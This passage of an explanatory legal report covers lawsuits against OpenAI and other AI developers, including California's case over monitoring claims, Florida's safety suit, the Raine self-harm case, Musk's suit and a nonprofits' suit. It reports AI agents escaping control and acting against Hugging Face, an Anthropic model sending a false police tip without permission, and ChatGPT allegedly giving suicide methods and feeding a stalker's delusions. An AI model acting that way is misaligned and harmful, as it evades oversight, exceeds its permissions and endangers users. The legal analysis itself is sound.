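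He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the misconduct. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the total depends heavily on what the court counts:

| If each of these is a violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
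| A hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A Californian who received a misleading statement (invented figure) | 100,000 | $500 million |

The last method has some support in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), where the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people to whom a company's salespeople had made false statements. The method is harder to apply to a web page because the state would have to estimate how many people saw the page. Judges can also set the penalty per violation well below the maximum. But total penalties under the state's consumer law can still be large. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

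No court had ruled on either of California's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case on November 17, the day after Bonta filed it. Next, OpenAI will probably ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the case before either side has to prove anything.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on June 1, over the safety of ChatGPT itself. The complaint runs to more than 80 pages and names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

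In his lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier disputes the company's assurance that ChatGPT was safe. He alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts, including its own, put speed and profit ahead of users' safety, played down ChatGPT's dangerous errors, and collected children's data without meaningful parental oversight. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's examples include the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

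Florida should find it easier than California to show that OpenAI's statements mattered to customers. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager cares whether it is safe for teenagers, while few subscribers choose one because of how the company isolates experimental models. But "safe" is vaguer than "monitored". OpenAI can argue that no reasonable person takes it to mean that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, so Florida will need to point to more specific claims or show that the company withheld particular warnings.

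Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order against collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the state's Attorney General calls "reckless and willful conduct". Personal liability would be a stronger deterrent than a fine paid by the company, but it requires proof of what Altman himself knew and did.

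By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI had responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The AP reported no court findings against the company.

### The Model Spec and self-harm

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Two months later they amended their complaint to argue that the company had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm, citing successive versions of those rules. The older rules come from guidelines dated July 2022, which OpenAI later published, and the newer ones are in its Model Spec.

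| Version | What the model should do | What the change did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" | |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let a distressed user feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; it "should not change or quit the conversation" | Looser, because the model keeps talking; stricter, because it must offer help |
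| Model Spec, February 2025 | Still never encourage or enable self-harm | The family calls it looser because OpenAI moved suicide from its disallowed content to guidance on taking care in risky situations |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Apply similar care to signs of delusion or mania | Stricter, but six months after Adam died |

The family's comparison is strong in one respect, because a model that refuses and stops can't draw a suicidal teenager into months of conversation. OpenAI replaced the refusal days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. By the family's account, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and the share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

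But the 2022 rule was mainly about requests for harmful content, while the 2024 rule was about people in distress. Many clinicians would object to a chatbot that answered a confession of suicidal thoughts with "I can't answer that". Adam's use might have risen because the February change made the chatbot more engaging, or because he turned to it more often as his condition worsened.

The wording of the rules is also hard to link to Adam's death, because a model does not always follow its rules. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with Adam in technical detail, which would have broken both the 2022 and 2024 rules against helping someone harm themselves. The alleged conversations may therefore be better evidence that OpenAI failed to make the model follow its rules than that the 2024 rules were too weak. Either failure could be enough for a negligence claim.

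OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI was therefore also relying on its own published rules. Its argument would be more convincing if the company had checked users' ages, and is hard to reconcile with its Model Spec, which sets out how the model should respond to users who are considering self-harm.

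Other plaintiffs are trying negligent undertaking, a theory that gives safety promises more legal weight. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside product liability, failure to warn and unfair competition. Under the theory, someone who starts protecting another person must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start. For example, a company that announced it would alert a trusted contact when a user was in danger might be liable if it ran the service carelessly and a family had relied on it. A general statement that it cares about users' wellbeing would probably not be enough.

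Some of these cases do not depend on a published text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions. Her central allegation is that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous. If she can prove that, she may not need to show that OpenAI also broke a written rule.

### Founding promises and Musk v. OpenAI

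Elon Musk's case against OpenAI concerned promises the company made at its founding. When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI said it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it declared in its founding certificate that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. Musk, a co-founder, gave it roughly $38 million. He argued that its leaders and Microsoft had turned a charity into a business that made them rich.

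By the spring 2026 trial, Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted OpenAI's allegedly wrongful gains returned to the nonprofit and Altman removed. OpenAI answered that Musk had known about plans for a for-profit arm, had wanted to control it, and was now trying to hold back a competitor to his own AI company.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the result is not a ruling that OpenAI kept its founding promises, and it does not vindicate the company's restructuring.

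The time limit for suing over a broken published commitment often starts when a person knows, or should know, about the breach. A dated revision log can help a plaintiff prove that a company changed a promise, but it can also help the company argue that the plaintiff should have noticed years ago and has sued too late.

The trial still made information public, including Zico Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's safety committee. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to reconsider his 2025 agreement with OpenAI in light of the new evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Even a plaintiff who loses can give regulators and watchdogs documents they could not have obtained themselves.

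A smaller case shows how easily a plaintiff can overstate a promise. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI in federal court to stop it from offering ChatGPT in the state until it could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay published by Today Headline, he accuses the company of walking back a promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. The 2023 pledge was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", to be used over four years. As the company bought more chips, that amount would become a smaller share of the total, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge while using far less than 20% of its total computing power for safety. The pledge was still definite enough for an auditor to check.

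OpenAI responded that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Courts use the political question doctrine to avoid deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The doctrine is a stronger defense against a request to ban a product statewide than against a narrow claim that a company misdescribed its own conduct.

### The nonprofits' case against five companies

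On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the companies' warnings about AI and argue that the warnings are correct. They mostly do not accuse the companies of breaking promises.

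Their examples include Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They also cite Anthropic's November share prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They contrast these warnings with the companies' decision to keep building more capable systems and with a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

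The nonprofits want an injunction to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they lost money or property. They must also persuade a judge to make a decision with enormous economic consequences under a statute that does not mention AI. California courts sometimes decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and this looks like a case where they would. The lawsuit was three weeks old in early December.

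The quotations also vary in their value as evidence. In 2015, Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The complaint presents this remark as frank, while the Hawaii plaintiff quotes it but concedes that Altman was "probably joking". Anthropic's prospectus is much better evidence because misleading investors carries legal risk.

### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise less

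A company that reads these complaints might conclude that it should publish less, because a company that had measured and published nothing would have given the complainants less to quote. California is now using OpenAI's reports on its monitoring failures as evidence, the Raines are using its detailed rules on self-harm, and the nonprofits are using Amodei's candid statements about the risks.

*Kasky v. Nike* is a useful precedent. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike under the Unfair Competition Law over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the statements were part of a political debate and that the Constitution protected them. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled that they were commercial speech, so the state could hold Nike liable if they were false or misleading. Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility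 report from the public.

Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, without a trial on whether its statements were true. In 2005 it published a new report and a list of more than 700 factories that made its products. These disclosures were easier to check than its earlier assurances. The episode suggests that a lawsuit can suppress disclosure for a few years without suppressing it permanently, but this is only one company, and customers and campaigners were pressing Nike for information.

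Staying silent would also protect an AI company less than it might hope. The claims for nuisance, negligence and product liability do not require a public promise, and plaintiffs can obtain internal rules and test results by court order. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and securities law requires companies selling shares to disclose serious risks. A company that never looked for escaped agents could not easily defend itself by saying it did not know about them, because a jury may consider what it should have known.

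The three kinds of statement deserve different treatment. If a company falsely claimed to monitor its agents constantly, liability gives it a reason to correct the claim, and the public loses nothing if the claim disappears. A lawsuit over a warning is more troubling, because the company told people the truth. Candid reports of failure fall in between. A court could hardly ignore them, because they are often the only evidence that an earlier assurance was false, but companies will be slower to write them if every report leads to a larger penalty.

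The more likely harm is that companies will weaken the wording of their commitments. A lawyer can protect a company from a deception claim by changing "we monitor all internal use" to "we invest in monitoring", and the company doesn't have to admit anything or change its practice. OpenAI's softly worded compliance framework fits this pattern, but it predates California's lawsuit.

Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard, so that a company can't reduce its obligations by using vaguer wording. They can also protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A 1995 federal law protects many companies from investors' lawsuits over predictions that come with meaningful warnings, though not in an initial public offering. A judge can also set a lower penalty for a company that found and disclosed its own failure promptly.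 OpenAI could ask for that in California, but Bonta would answer that he is still waiting for the full list of incidents.
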